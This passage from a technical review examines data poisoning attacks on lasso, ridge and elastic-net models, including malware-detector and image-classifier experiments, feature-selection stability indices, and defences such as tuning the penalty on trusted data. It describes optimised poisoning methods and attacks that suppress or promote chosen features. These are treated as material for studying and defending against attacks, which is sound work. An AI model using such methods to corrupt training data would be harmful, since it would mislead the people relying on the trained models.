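With 500,000 training points, 1,000 features (five of them relevant), σ = 1 and Ψ = 0.5, the limit on k is 12 poisoned points, or 0.0024% of the data. Each relevant weight must also be at least 0.27. With 5,000 points, the theorem would require true weights to be both above 2.6 and below 1, so it cannot apply. The limit on k grows only as the square root of n because λ shrinks as the dataset grows, and a smaller λ lowers the threshold that keeps irrelevant features out. The theorem's conditions therefore allow more poisoned points in a larger dataset, but a smaller poisoned fraction.

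Smith and Thakurta also gave a test that a defender can run on a particular dataset. Among other things, it checks that the pull on every unused feature is below λ/2, with an extra margin for each further point, and that no selected weight is close to zero. The defender must supply values for s and Ψ. Because the guarantee covers the removal of any k points, the test also works on data that is already poisoned. If the poisoned dataset passes, removing the attacker's k added points would leave the selected features unchanged.

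The weights can still change when the set of selected features is fixed, but in these conditions the data limit how much. Curvature of 0.5 in every relevant direction is 50 times what an L2 penalty with λ = 0.01 would add. *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint* (2020) also treats feature selection and weight fitting separately, for learners that limit the number of nonzero weights directly. For any fixed set of features, strong convexity gives stability of order 1/n. The choice of features is stable with high probability only when the relevant features have a strong enough signal.

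Cross-validation can be unreliable for comparing two lasso models, even on randomly drawn data with no attacker. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) reports that a single lasso model can be stable enough for cross-validation to measure its error reliably, but the difference between two lasso models is not stable enough if even one true weight is zero. Ridge is stable enough in both cases.

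### Restoring stability

The elastic net repairs the lasso by adding back some of the L2 curvature. The derivation for L2 in the previous section carries over, because the L1 part is convex and cannot cancel that curvature. If an attacker replaces k points, the weights move by at most

2kLR/((1 − ρ)λn).

With ρ = ½, the limit is twice as large as for a pure L2 penalty with the same λ. In the two-word example, one message moves the weights 0.2 apart, to 0.5 and 0.3. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* that the elastic net is uniformly stable. In the notation used here, their constant is 4L²R²/((1 − ρ)λn), twice the value derived here for one replaced point.

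The elastic net still sets weak features to exactly zero, so it keeps the threshold. It avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it does not discard one of two copies of a feature at random. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced the method and described this as a grouping effect, in which strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together.

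Adding a very small L2 term to the L1 penalty is not enough, because the stability guarantee depends on the size of that term and disappears as it shrinks to zero. Wibisono and colleagues noted that the solution then approaches the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That solution splits weight evenly between identical features, but a single training point can still upset the even split.

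Another compromise is to penalise Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ with p between 1 and 2. Wibisono and colleagues proved that these penalties are also uniformly stable, but the stability bound grows quickly as p approaches 1. For the hinge loss at λ = 0.01, the bound is 12 times as large for p = 1.5 as for p = 2, and almost 800 times as large for p = 1.1. These penalties also lack the lasso's threshold, because their slope is zero at wⱼ = 0.

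Another way to get a guarantee is to add randomness. The "stable LASSO" in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) builds up the weights in steps, each of which moves them towards a model with a single feature. The algorithm adds random noise to the candidates' scores before choosing that feature. Two features with nearly equal scores then both have a good chance of being chosen. One training point can shift those odds only slightly, although the guarantee weakens with each step.

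*Nearly Optimal Private LASSO* (Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang, 2015) gives a version of the LASSO that satisfies differential privacy. Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^η, apart from a tiny allowance. The method needs bounded feature values but makes no assumption about how the features correlate, so it covers copied features. It adds prediction error that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3).

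The factor compounds with every poisoned point. At η = 0.1, ten poisoned points can multiply the probability of a harmful model by up to 2.7, so a 1% chance becomes at most 2.7%. Fifty points, or 1% of a 5,000-point training set, can multiply it by up to 148. The limit for the same initial chance then exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Smith and Thakurta proposed another option, voting, in which the defender draws many random subsamples, selects features on each and keeps the set selected most often. Each training point appears in only a few subsamples, so it can change only a few votes. If each subsample contains about 1% of the data, and the winning set gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%, the attacker needs to add or remove more than 20 points to change the winner. But with 5,000 training points, each subsample would contain only about 50 examples, and by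 their analysis the defender would need tens of thousands of subsamples.

A defender who wants to know which features matter can also report several stable models instead of one and mark which features can replace each other, as *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) recommends. In the company name example, the report would list the two words as substitutes, so a sudden change from one to the other would be easy to recognise.

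### The lasso as robust regression

Xu and colleagues also proved that the lasso is a form of robust regression, which seems to contradict their own theorem. They wrote the training data as a table with one row per example and one column per feature, and supposed that each column contains an unknown error of length at most c. The learner looks for the weights whose prediction error is smallest in the worst case. The proof shows that this is the same as minimising

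‖y − Xw‖ + c‖w‖₁.

An error of length c in one feature's column changes the predictions by at most c times the size of that feature's weight. In the worst case, the changes from all the columns line up with the existing prediction error and add c‖w‖₁ to its length. Minimising this total gives the same solutions as the lasso with a suitably converted λ, even though the lasso squares the length of the prediction error.

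The two results are compatible because the robust-regression result limits the worst-case prediction error of the chosen weights, while the stability theorem concerns how far those weights can move. In the two-word example, the solutions (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) are far apart but equally robust, because they have the same worst-case error on the clean data. Ridge has a similar interpretation, with one limit on the combined error of all columns, so this kind of robustness doesn't distinguish a stable penalty from an unstable one. Even unpenalised least squares is robust in this sense to label errors of bounded total length, because they add only a constant to the worst case, although flipped labels can still move its weights.

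The assumed errors also differ from a typical poisoning attack. With 5,000 training points, λ = 0.01 and a root-mean-square prediction error of 0.5, the equivalent c is about 1.4. That allows an error of 0.02 in every entry of a column. If feature values lie between 0 and 1, it also allows a column's entries to change completely, from 0 to 1 or back, in only two rows. An attacker who rewrites 250 rows can produce an error of length about 16 in every column. Without a limit on feature values, changing a single row can produce an error larger than any c.

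Work on signal recovery often calls the lasso stable under a similar assumption. For example, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Recovery Stability of Dantzig Selector and LASSO*, Zhao and Li (2016) assumed a limit on the measurement error and asked how far the recovered signal could be from the true one. Xiao and colleagues gave a statistical reason to be cautious about such claims. L1 protects against random disturbances by using fewer features, which reduces the model's variance but introduces some bias. Poisoning pushes the training data systematically in one direction, so it adds to the bias.

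For attacks that alter inputs after training, the best penalty depends on how the attacker can change them. If every feature can change by at most a small amount t, the score can change by at most t‖w‖₁, which an L1 penalty limits. If the whole change has Euclidean length at most t, the score can change by at most t‖w‖₂, which an L2 penalty limits. If the attacker can change only a few features but by a large amount, the largest weight matters most, and spreading the weight over many features is safer. For example, changing one feature by 1 shifts the score by up to 0.8 under the weights (0.8, 0), but by only 0.4 under (0.4, 0.4).

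## How poisoning corrupts feature selection

When features are interchangeable, a single training point can decide which of them the lasso keeps. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues showed on real security data that poison making up less than 5% of the training set made the lasso's choice of features almost random.

### A malware detector for PDF files

PDF files can contain scripts and programs, and keywords in the file describe its contents. A detector can count these keywords and learn which counts indicate malware. Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones. They took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files in chronological order and used the count of each keyword as a feature. They then drew five pairs of sets from the remaining files, each with 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing, and averaged the results.

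They trained the lasso, ridge and the elastic net (with ρ = ½), each with its own best λ, which they did not retune for the attack. The attacker added up to 75 poisoned files to the 300 clean ones, bringing the poisoning fraction to as much as 20%. A step-by-step search placed these files where they would most increase the learner's training objective, measured on clean files. The attacker was not trying to change which features were selected, so any disruption of the selection was a side effect.

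Without poison, the lasso, ridge and the elastic net all had very small errors. At 20% poison, the lasso's error had risen from about 2% to about 20%, or from roughly 100 misclassified test files to 1,000. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. The damage to ridge is consistent with the theory, because 20% poison is far more than the L2 stability bound could certify in the earlier examples.

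A cruder attack that copied random training files and flipped their labels did much less harm at the same poisoning fractions. Most of the optimised attack's damage therefore came from where its points lay, not just from their wrong labels. A defence that withstands random label errors may still fail against a deliberate attack.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the features and the learning method but not the training set. This attacker designed the poison using a separate sample of 300 files from the same source, and it did about as much damage as poison designed with full knowledge.

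### Measuring how far the selection moved

To compare the features selected before and after poisoning, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Kuncheva (2007) proposed in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. It applies to two sets of k features, chosen from d features in all, that have r features in common. Two random sets also overlap. Each feature in the second set has a k/d chance of belonging to the first, so the expected overlap is k²/d. The index subtracts this chance overlap and divides by the largest possible excess over chance:

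(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d).

Identical sets score 1, and random sets score about 0. If each set contains 30 of the 114 features, the expected overlap by chance is 900/114, or about 7.9, so two sets that share 20 features score (20 − 7.9)/(30 − 7.9) = 0.55. If each set contains 50 features, the expected overlap is about 22, so sharing 20 gives an index slightly below zero.

Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute size of their weights and calculated the index for the top 30 and the top 50. The index fell quickly towards zero for the lasso and the elastic net, and more slowly for ridge. For the lasso, fewer than 5% poisoned points were enough for this drop, or at most 15 files added to the 300 clean ones. An index of zero means that only about eight of the original top 30 features remain.

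From this, they concluded that an attacker "can almost arbitrarily control feature selection". The index does not support a claim that strong, because it measures only how much the attack disrupts the selection, and an attacker who can disrupt the selection cannot necessarily force it to include a particular feature.

An index of zero also does not mean the model has become inaccurate. Kuncheva noted that a dataset can have many different feature subsets of about equal quality. Suppose each of the 30 selected keywords has its own near copy among the other 84. A model that switched to the 30 copies would have an index of −0.36 but make almost the same predictions on clean files. A model could also keep all 30 features, and so have an index of 1, but misclassify many files because poisoning had changed the weights.

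In the malware results, ridge kept a more stable ranking than the lasso, but at 20% poison its error was nearly as high. A defender who only needs correct predictions should therefore give more weight to the error rates than to the index, which matters more to someone who interprets the selected features, such as a medical researcher looking for genes linked to a disease.

### Why ridge kept a more stable ranking

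Xiao and colleagues suggested that ridge has the advantage because it keeps more features and because it spreads the weight more evenly among them, which reduces the effect of any one training point. The earlier example of two interchangeable words supports the second reason, since one message moved the lasso's weights much further than ridge's.

However, spreading the weights evenly is not enough to keep a ranking stable. If the 30th feature has a weight of 0.051 and the 31st has 0.049, a relative shift of just over 0.002 swaps them. The top 30 stays the same only if the weights move less than the gaps between them. Spreading the weight can make those gaps smaller, so ridge's advantage must also depend on how little its weights moved.

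The elastic net also complicates the explanation. It too shares weight between similar features, but its index fell quickly, like the lasso's. Its L2 part may have been too weak to matter. At ρ = ½, that part adds half as much curvature as ridge with the same λ, and each method had its own λ. To separate the effects, an experiment would have to hold the L2 part fixed and vary only the L1 part. Xiao and colleagues did not do this, and presented their explanation only as a possibility.

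Comparing the methods by their top 30 features may also be unfair. Ridge seldom gives any feature a weight of exactly zero, so it normally selects all 114 features, and the experimenters imposed the top-30 cut. For the lasso, the same cut can misrepresent what the method selected. Suppose the lasso keeps the same 20 features before and after the attack. The other ten places in the top 30 then go to features with zero weight, whose order is arbitrary. If the software fills those places at random, the lists from before and after the attack share about 21 features and the index is 0.60, even though the lasso's selection has not changed. If the software uses a fixed order, the index is 1.

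In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) identified the underlying problem, which is that Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size, but the number of features that an L1 penalty selects varies from one training set to another. This makes the index unsuitable for comparing different types of selection method. Cutting every ranking at the same k makes the calculation possible, but the index then measures the stability of the ranking, not of the lasso's own selection.

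Nogueira and colleagues proposed a measure based on how consistently each feature appears over repeated runs. If feature j appears in a share pⱼ of M runs, the variance of its selection is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)M/(M − 1). A feature that appears in every run or in none has zero variance, and one that appears in half the runs has the most. With k̄ as the average number of selected features, the measure is

1 − (average variance over all features) / ((k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)).

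The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. When every run selects the same number of features, the result equals Kuncheva's index averaged over all pairs of runs. They suggested reading values below 0.40 as poor agreement and values above 0.75 as excellent, so the 0.55 in the earlier example falls between the two.

The new measure works for the lasso's own selection, but it is undefined for a method that keeps every feature in every run, because the denominator is then zero. The comparison by Xiao and colleagues is therefore fair for a user who would rank the ridge weights and keep the top 30. It is weaker evidence that the lasso's own selection is less stable, unless the lasso kept at least 30 features. The error rates do not have this problem because they come from the trained models, not the rankings.

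### Attacks that choose the features

An attacker may want a particular feature in or out of the model. Xiao and colleagues gave the example of a spammer who tries to stop a filter from selecting the words the spammer uses most. They described this kind of attack but did not test it.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) tests feature selection against a different kind of attacker, one who sees the whole dataset and may alter any of it, including every label and feature value, as long as the total change stays within a budget. The attacker chooses some features to suppress and others to promote, and tries to keep the remaining weights unchanged to avoid detection. This attacker is more like someone who has tampered with a sensor or data feed than someone who contributes a few files.

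The lasso's threshold makes such an attack harder to plan, because the attacker can't tell from a zero weight which changes would help to bring the feature in. Li and colleagues solved this by replacing the lasso with a smooth approximation in which an unused feature's weight responds slightly to every change. They used those responses to guide their changes step by step, scaling the changes back whenever they exceeded the budget, and gradually made the approximation more exact.

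The first test used data with 30 examples and 50 features, ten of which were relevant. Changing only the labels suppressed one randomly chosen weight and promoted another, while the rest stayed almost the same. The attack budget was generous, allowing a total change of length 5 when a typical label vector in this set-up has a length of about 17.

Another experiment used real measurements of petrol to predict its octane rating from the intensity of its spectrum at 401 wavelengths. Neighbouring wavelengths carry nearly the same information, which makes the lasso's choice between them especially easy to change. The attack suppressed two wavelengths that the lasso had relied on and brought in two that it had left out. On the test data, R², the share of the variation in octane rating that the model explains, fell from 0.979 to 0.694. The dataset has only 60 samples, 12 of them for testing, so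 the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also attacked the group lasso, a variant that keeps or drops weights in whole groups. In a simulation, 30 sensors picked up signals from four sources, and the group lasso had to work out which of 50 possible directions the signals came from. By altering the sensor readings, the attack hid one real source and created a false one. The attacker could change each reading by up to 1.5, or 15 times the standard deviation of the noise. Li and colleagues thought the attack would be hard to detect because the altered readings looked like ordinary noise, but a receiver that knew its normal noise level could probably detect changes close to 1.5.

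Their last test used climate records from 403 ocean locations to predict the temperature in Brazil. They used the sparse group lasso, which selects groups of features and individual features within them. On clean data, the most important location was in the ocean close to Brazil. The attacker could change each value by at most 0.2, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the temperature in the test data. This was enough to suppress the nearby location and promote another, so the model misidentified which part of the ocean was related to Brazil's temperature. R² on the test data fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

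These experiments show that an attacker can control which features are selected, which Kuncheva's index could not show, although the attacker had much more freedom than in the malware study. They do not show whether L1 is more vulnerable than L2 to this control, because Li and colleagues tested only the lasso and its variants. The researchers also did not compare their attacks with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage required careful planning.

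### An attacker who cannot see the training data

The attacks studied by Li and colleagues relied on full access to the data. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) examines how much that access helps by comparing two attackers who both know the learning method and the distribution the data comes from. The data-aware attacker sees the training set before designing the poison, while the data-oblivious attacker does not. Each adds k points of limited size and succeeds if the lasso's selected features change.

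Deng and colleagues proved that the gap between data-oblivious and data-aware attackers can be arbitrarily wide. For any k and any two probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, there is a regression problem in which the lasso almost always finds the correct features on clean data. No data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time on that problem, but some data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time.

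The proof relies on an unstable feature, meaning one that the lasso leaves out but that k poisoned points can bring in. In a finite sample, every irrelevant feature has some accidental correlation with the label. For most of these features, the resulting pull on the coefficient is well below λ, but if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be close to λ.

For example, suppose there are 5,000 irrelevant features, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unstable. The chance that at least one is unstable is 99.3%, and an attacker who sees the data can find it. An attacker who cannot see the data has to guess, and each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Targeting many features at once doesn't help, because the size of each point is limited, so spreading the poison across features weakens its effect on each one.

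Deng and colleagues used independent, normally distributed features. The irrelevant features are then statistically identical, so knowing the distribution does not help predict which one will be unstable. They also showed that Smith and Thakurta's limit on the number of poisoned points, which holds even against an attacker who sees everything, is tight on such data. If the attacker cannot see the data, the lasso tolerates more poisoned points.

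Deng and colleagues varied the attacker's access to the training set from 0% to 100% and counted the poisoned points needed to get a new feature selected. On artificial data with 300 examples and 500,000 features, an attacker with no access needed many more points on average than one with full access. Results were similar on two medical datasets, with 187 and 171 patients and thousands of genes each. Even with access to half of the data, the attacker could not identify the most unstable gene. On images of handwritten digits, access to a much smaller share of the data helped the attacker, which they attributed to the lower noise in that dataset.

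This seems to conflict with the malware study, where an attacker with substitute data did as well as one with the real training set. The results probably differ because of what makes a feature vulnerable. An attacker can find the weakness in any sample of reasonable size if it comes from a lasting property of the data, such as two keywords that usually occur together, but not if it comes from an accidental correlation in the training sample. The attackers' goals also differed, since Xiao and colleagues wanted to raise the overall error, which many different changes to the model could achieve, while Deng and colleagues looked for the easiest single feature to add.

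Keeping the training set secret is therefore most useful when there are many noisy features and few examples, as in genetics. Deng and colleagues suggested it for organisations that use cryptography to train a model jointly while each sees only its own records. Secrecy makes an attack harder but not impossible, since an attacker who adds enough points can get almost any feature selected. It also doesn't protect against an insider who can read the whole dataset.

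Seeing the training data also helps attackers against models other than the lasso. For a linear classifier trained without a penalty to minimise its number of errors, Deng and colleagues proved that a data-aware attacker with a poisoning fraction ε can add an error proportional to ε, while a data-oblivious attacker can add at most a multiple of ε² on average. At ε = 0.05, ε² is one twentieth of ε. However, the data-oblivious attacker in this result also does not know the true boundary, so the gap is not due only to the hidden training points.

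### Other selection methods and recent work

Feature selection without an L1 penalty is also vulnerable, so replacing the lasso with a filter method is not a defence in itself. Filter methods score features by their statistical relationship to the label before any model is trained. One of them, mRMR, selects features that are informative about the label but do not repeat each other. *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (Liu and Ditzler, 2019) introduced the first poisoning attack on this type of method. Gupta, Golota and Ditzler later tested mRMR and two related filters on five benchmark datasets and found that poisoned points could make the selections significantly less stable.

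More recent work often studies cruder corruption than the optimised poison of 2015. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) compares the lasso with a method that starts from an outlier-resistant regression. On clean data, both selected exactly the right eight groups of related features. After a large upward shift in 5% of the labels, the lasso still found all eight groups, but it added unnecessary ones in 40% of fits. With 10% of the labels shifted, its selection was exactly right in 80% of fits, up from 60%, so chance probably explains some of the difference between the two rates. The robust method selected exactly the right groups every time.

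However, the robust method never recovered the exact individual features, even on clean data. Some features were near copies of each other, including two with a correlation of 0.995. Resistance to outliers does not help a learner identify which of two near copies is the true cause. For such data, trying to recover whole groups of features is more reasonable than trying to recover individual ones. A stability index that treats near copies as different features will exaggerate the damage from an attack.

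*RobustLDS* (2026) reviews mathematical analyses of regression in which an attacker may corrupt a fraction ε of the examples arbitrarily. Several of the methods replace the squared loss with one that limits the effect of large errors, and some of these keep the L1 penalty to select features. For a model with s relevant features, one result gives a weight error of order √(sε), ignoring logarithmic factors. This expression does not depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data does not reduce it if the attacker still controls the same share.

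*Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains LassoNet, a neural network with built-in feature selection, on deliberately altered inputs to make the selection more stable. On a set of coloured digit images, this made the selected features 6.3% more reproducible and barely changed their number. The alterations are small and chosen by the defender. Poisoned examples can be much further from the clean data and can have false labels, so the improvement may not extend to poisoning.

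## Choosing the penalty strength when the data may be poisoned

The protection from either penalty depends on λ, and a value that suits clean data may be far too small once an attacker has added poison. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier studies had underestimated regularisation because they kept λ fixed while adding more and more poison. Those studies found that regularised models were fragile, but a defender who adjusts λ to the poisoned data can do better.

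### Tuning λ on trusted data

A defender cannot use the training loss to detect that λ is too small, because the training data include the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore assumed a trusted validation set, a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean and keeps out of training. An organisation might get one by carefully checking a few of its data sources. The defender trains the model at several values of λ and keeps the value that gives the lowest loss on the trusted set.

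The earlier two-axis example shows why this helps. The clean data produce a weight of 2 along the first axis, where the curvature is 0.1, and a weight of 0 along the second, where the curvature is 0.001. The poisoned points among the 5,000 training points push the weights along the second axis. A larger λ shrinks the weight they create there, but it also pulls the first weight below 2. Along each axis, the loss on trusted data rises by half the curvature times the squared distance from the clean weight. The best λ minimises the total rise.

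| Poisoned points | Best λ on trusted data | Tilt of the boundary at that λ | Tilt at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 16° | 45° |
| 20 | 0.004 | 23° | 63° |
| 40 | 0.006 | 31° | 76° |

The clean data in this example contain no noise, so the best λ before the attack is zero. A study that tuned λ on the clean data and kept it fixed would report the tilts in the last column. Retuning λ reduces them by more than half, but much of the damage remains.

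If the training set is the same, retuning λ cannot do worse on the trusted set than keeping it fixed, because the defender could always pick the fixed value again. How much retuning helps against an attacker who expects it remains an open question.

### An attacker who expects the tuning

To model such an attacker, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues added λ to the upper level of the two-level problem described earlier:

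minimise over λ, and maximise over P in Φ, the average loss of ŵ(P, λ) on the trusted set,

where ŵ(P, λ) minimises the training objective over the clean and poisoned points together.

The attacker knows the trusted set but cannot change it. The attacker tries to raise the model's error on that set, while the defender tries to lower it.

In the formula, the defender commits to a λ and the attacker then finds the worst poison for it. A real defender usually tunes λ after collecting the data, and moving second can only help. An exact solution would therefore give an upper limit on the trusted loss that an attacker could force on a defender who retunes. Finding one is as impractical as it was for the original problem, so the researchers used gradients to look for an approximate solution.

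For an L2 penalty, raising λ by a small amount δ changes the trained weights w by about −δH⁻¹w, where H is the Hessian of the training objective. If this lowers the trusted loss, the defender should raise λ. The attacker can use a similar formula to work out how to change each feature of each poisoned point. Both formulas hold only after training has converged, and inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights.

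The researchers avoided both problems with reverse-mode differentiation, which traces the effect of a change back through the training process:

1. Train the classifier for a set number of gradient steps and store the weights after each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the trusted loss at the final weights.
3. Go back through the stored steps from last to first, working out how a change in λ or in a poisoned feature at each step would have altered the final loss.
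4. Add up these effects to get the gradients for λ and for the poisoned points.

They then shifted the poisoned points as described earlier, adjusted λ to lower the trusted loss, and retrained from the start. One backward pass computes the gradient for every variable, which matters because 350 poisoned images with 784 pixels each have 274,400 adjustable values. Too few training steps make the gradients inaccurate, while too many can fit the poison too closely to the trusted set.

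The gradients are needed to simulate the attacker, but a defender with a single λ can choose its value without them, by trying a list of candidates.

### Tests on image classifiers

The largest experiments, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published in 2023, used logistic regression to tell handwritten 0s from 8s, trousers from pullovers, and aeroplanes from frogs. Each task had 5,000 training images. The trusted set had 500 images for each of the first two tasks and 1,000 for the third.

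The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, in batches of 350. After optimising one batch, the researchers froze it and started on the next. They repeated the experiment ten times with different random splits of the data and measured the error on separate test images.

They compared four ways of setting the penalty, and optimised the poison separately against each:

- no penalty;
- a λ that they tuned by five-fold cross-validation on clean data and then held fixed;
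- a very large fixed λ;
- a λ that they learned on the trusted set while the attacker optimised the poison.

The experiments use an L2 penalty of ½e^λ‖w‖² and an L1 penalty of e^λ‖w‖₁, so their λ is the logarithm of the penalty factor. For the large fixed L2 penalty, the factor e^λ was 1,000 for the digits and clothing and 10,000 for the photographs. For L1, it was 50 for the digits, 25 for the clothing and 100 for the photographs. These factors almost certainly apply to the sum of the losses, not the average. With an average loss, an L1 factor of 50 would set every weight to zero, because no pixel's pull could exceed 1. Dividing by 5,000 converts the large L2 settings to λ = 0.2 and λ = 2 in this report's notation, and the L1 settings to 0.01, 0.005 and 0.02.

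The results had the same pattern for L1 and L2:

| Penalty setting | Test error without poison | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Low | Rises sharply |
| λ tuned on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Large fixed λ | Higher, especially for photographs | Rises moderately |
| λ learned on the trusted set | Low, similar to no penalty | Rises moderately, ending near the large fixed λ |

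Learning λ on trusted data avoids most of the accuracy loss that a large fixed λ causes, because the learned λ stays small unless the training data is poisoned.

The learned λ rose as the attacker added poison, then levelled off. A larger penalty also worsens the fit to clean images, so beyond some point raising it further probably hurts accuracy more than it helps. In the two-axis example, too, the best λ grows more slowly than the amount of poison.

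The best λ depends on the position of the poison as well as the amount. In the small demonstration with one planted point among 32 clean ones, the best λ varied with the point's position and was much larger where the point could do the most damage to an unpenalised classifier. No single λ can therefore be right for a given poisoning fraction.

L1 and L2 reduced the error by similar amounts, although L1 has no general stability guarantee. The researchers credited the trusted set, which let them find a suitable λ for either penalty. The results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns the worst possible training set and input, whereas this attacker gained only by raising the average loss. Poison can also shift the lasso's weight between two neighbouring pixels while changing few predictions, because the pixels are nearly always alike.

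A smaller set of experiments gave the same ordering for L2. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) used 512 training examples, 171 trusted ones and up to 85 poisoned ones (16.6%). The models had to distinguish 0s from 8s, T-shirts from pullovers, and dogs from fish, using features from a pretrained network for the last task. With a learned λ, the error stopped rising as the poison increased. They advised organisations that train on untrusted data to readjust λ regularly, since the right value changes with the attack.

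### Selected features under a learned λ

A λ that keeps the error low does not necessarily keep the selected features stable. In the 2023 experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the top-ranked features before and after poisoning using Kuncheva's index, as in the malware study. They compared the top 20, 40 and 80 pixels for the digits and up to the top 800 of 3,072 features for the photographs.

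The index fell in every case as the amount of poison increased. It fell furthest without a penalty, least with a large fixed λ, and generally somewhere in between with the learned λ. The defender had chosen the learned λ to reduce the loss on trusted images, and it was often smaller than the λ that would have kept the ranking most stable. Someone who needs stable features would have to tune λ for stability as well as error.

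L1 and L2 also differed here, with L2 keeping the top features more stable than L1 at a large λ, as the theory predicts. The earlier caution about comparing the two penalties by fixed-length lists also applies to this result.

### The disagreement with the malware study

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues aimed much of their criticism at the 2015 malware study, which they said gave an "overly pessimistic" view of both penalties. Their main objection was that it held λ constant at every level of poisoning.

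Xiao and colleagues probably kept λ fixed throughout their 2015 study, as their critics assumed, but the paper only partly settles the point. They wrote that they optimised λ by "retaining the best value over the entire regularization path", meaning that they computed solutions for a range of values and kept the best one. They did not specify which data they used to judge the best value, or whether they chose again after adding poison. Their attack, however, holds λ fixed. λ is a constant in the attacker's objective, and the algorithm retrains w and b after moving a poisoned point but never updates λ. The study also had no trusted validation set with which to choose a better value.

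Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned λ on clean data and kept that value under attack, a procedure they considered similar to the 2015 one. The error rose sharply, as it had for the malware detector, so both teams found that a penalty tuned for clean data offers little protection. The later experiments also showed that a defender with trusted examples can find a much better value.

You can't tell from clean data how large that value should be. For the digits in the smaller experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues searched for the best clean-data λ up to about 0.005 in the notation used here, and saw no improvement at larger values. The large fixed λ that held up well under attack was about 0.4, more than 70 times the top of that range.

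Retuning might have helped the malware detector less than it helped the image classifiers. Xiao and colleagues used the squared loss, which gives extreme points more influence than the logistic loss used in the image experiments. The malware detector also had only 300 clean training files. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not repeat the malware experiment with a learned λ, so nobody knows how much of the damage retuning would have prevented.

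### Cross-validation on poisoned data

Without trusted data, the standard way to choose λ is cross-validation. The defender splits the training data into, say, five parts, trains on four, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. If an attacker has poisoned the data, the held-out part normally contains poison too, so a model that has learned the poison gets a better score for predicting it.

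In the two-axis example, suppose the attacker plants identical points that end up evenly spread over the five parts. With either 10 or 40 poisoned points, the measured loss is lowest at λ = 0, where the planted weight is largest. Cross-validation therefore selects no penalty, and the boundary tilts by the full amount in the last column of the table. More data of the same kind would not help, because the share of poison in each part would stay the same.

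A single poisoned point is easier to handle. In four of the five cross-validation rounds, the point is in the training data and the defender measures the loss only on clean data. Those rounds favour a λ large enough to limit the point's influence. An attacker can remove this advantage by planting several copies of the point.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave this weakness as a reason for keeping a trusted set, but their experiments used cross-validation only on clean data. Theoretical work on random outliers supports their concern. Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance*, analysed linear regression with an L2 penalty when a fraction ε of the labels comes from a different source. They distinguished predicting new data that contain the same outliers from recovering the original relationship. Cross-validation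 on contaminated data serves the first goal, but a defender against poisoning wants to recover the original relationship.

In the simplest case, the outlying labels, a fraction ε of the total, are pure noise unrelated to the features. The average label for a given input is then 1 − ε times its true value. With the squared loss and plenty of data, the learned weights point in the right direction but are shortened by the same factor. If 30% of the labels are noise, the weights are 30% too short, however many examples the learner collects. Cross-validation on the contaminated data cannot reveal the problem, because the shortened weights predict contaminated labels best.

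A clean validation set reveals when the weights are too short, but raising λ would shorten them further. Vilucchio and colleagues showed that the defender needs to correct the length directly, by rescaling the weights with a factor chosen on clean data. For the squared loss, a mildly negative λ can sometimes make the same correction. If the outlying labels instead exaggerate the true relationship, the weights come out too long, and a positive λ chosen on clean data can correct them. A linear classifier does not have this problem with length, because rescaling w and b together does not move its boundary.

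The same analysis shows that a rising λ does not by itself indicate protection. When nearly all the labels are noise, the best prediction for contaminated data is close to zero, so the best λ for those data grows without limit. Cross-validation on poisoned data can therefore raise λ if the poison resembles noise, or keep it low if the poison has a consistent pattern. The outliers in this theory are random and affect only the labels, so the theory does not cover the worst an attacker could do.

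### How much depends on the trusted set

The benefit of a learned λ depends on having trusted examples that represent the data the model will be used on. In the 2023 experiments, the trusted set was a tenth or a fifth the size of the training set, and making it larger did not always help.

The experiments used the same training and test sets throughout and varied the size of the trusted set. With a learned λ, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error on the digits and clothing, but a larger one gave lower error on the photographs. The likely reason is that the simulated attacker also uses the trusted set. Poison designed to raise the loss on a few trusted images may fit those images too closely and do less harm to new ones. A larger trusted set helps the defender choose λ, but it also helps the attacker design poison that works on new images.

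This drawback depends on the attacker knowing the trusted examples. A defender who keeps them secret might benefit more from adding to them, although an attacker could collect similar ones. Regularisation still reduced the damage for every size of trusted set tested, especially under strong attacks.

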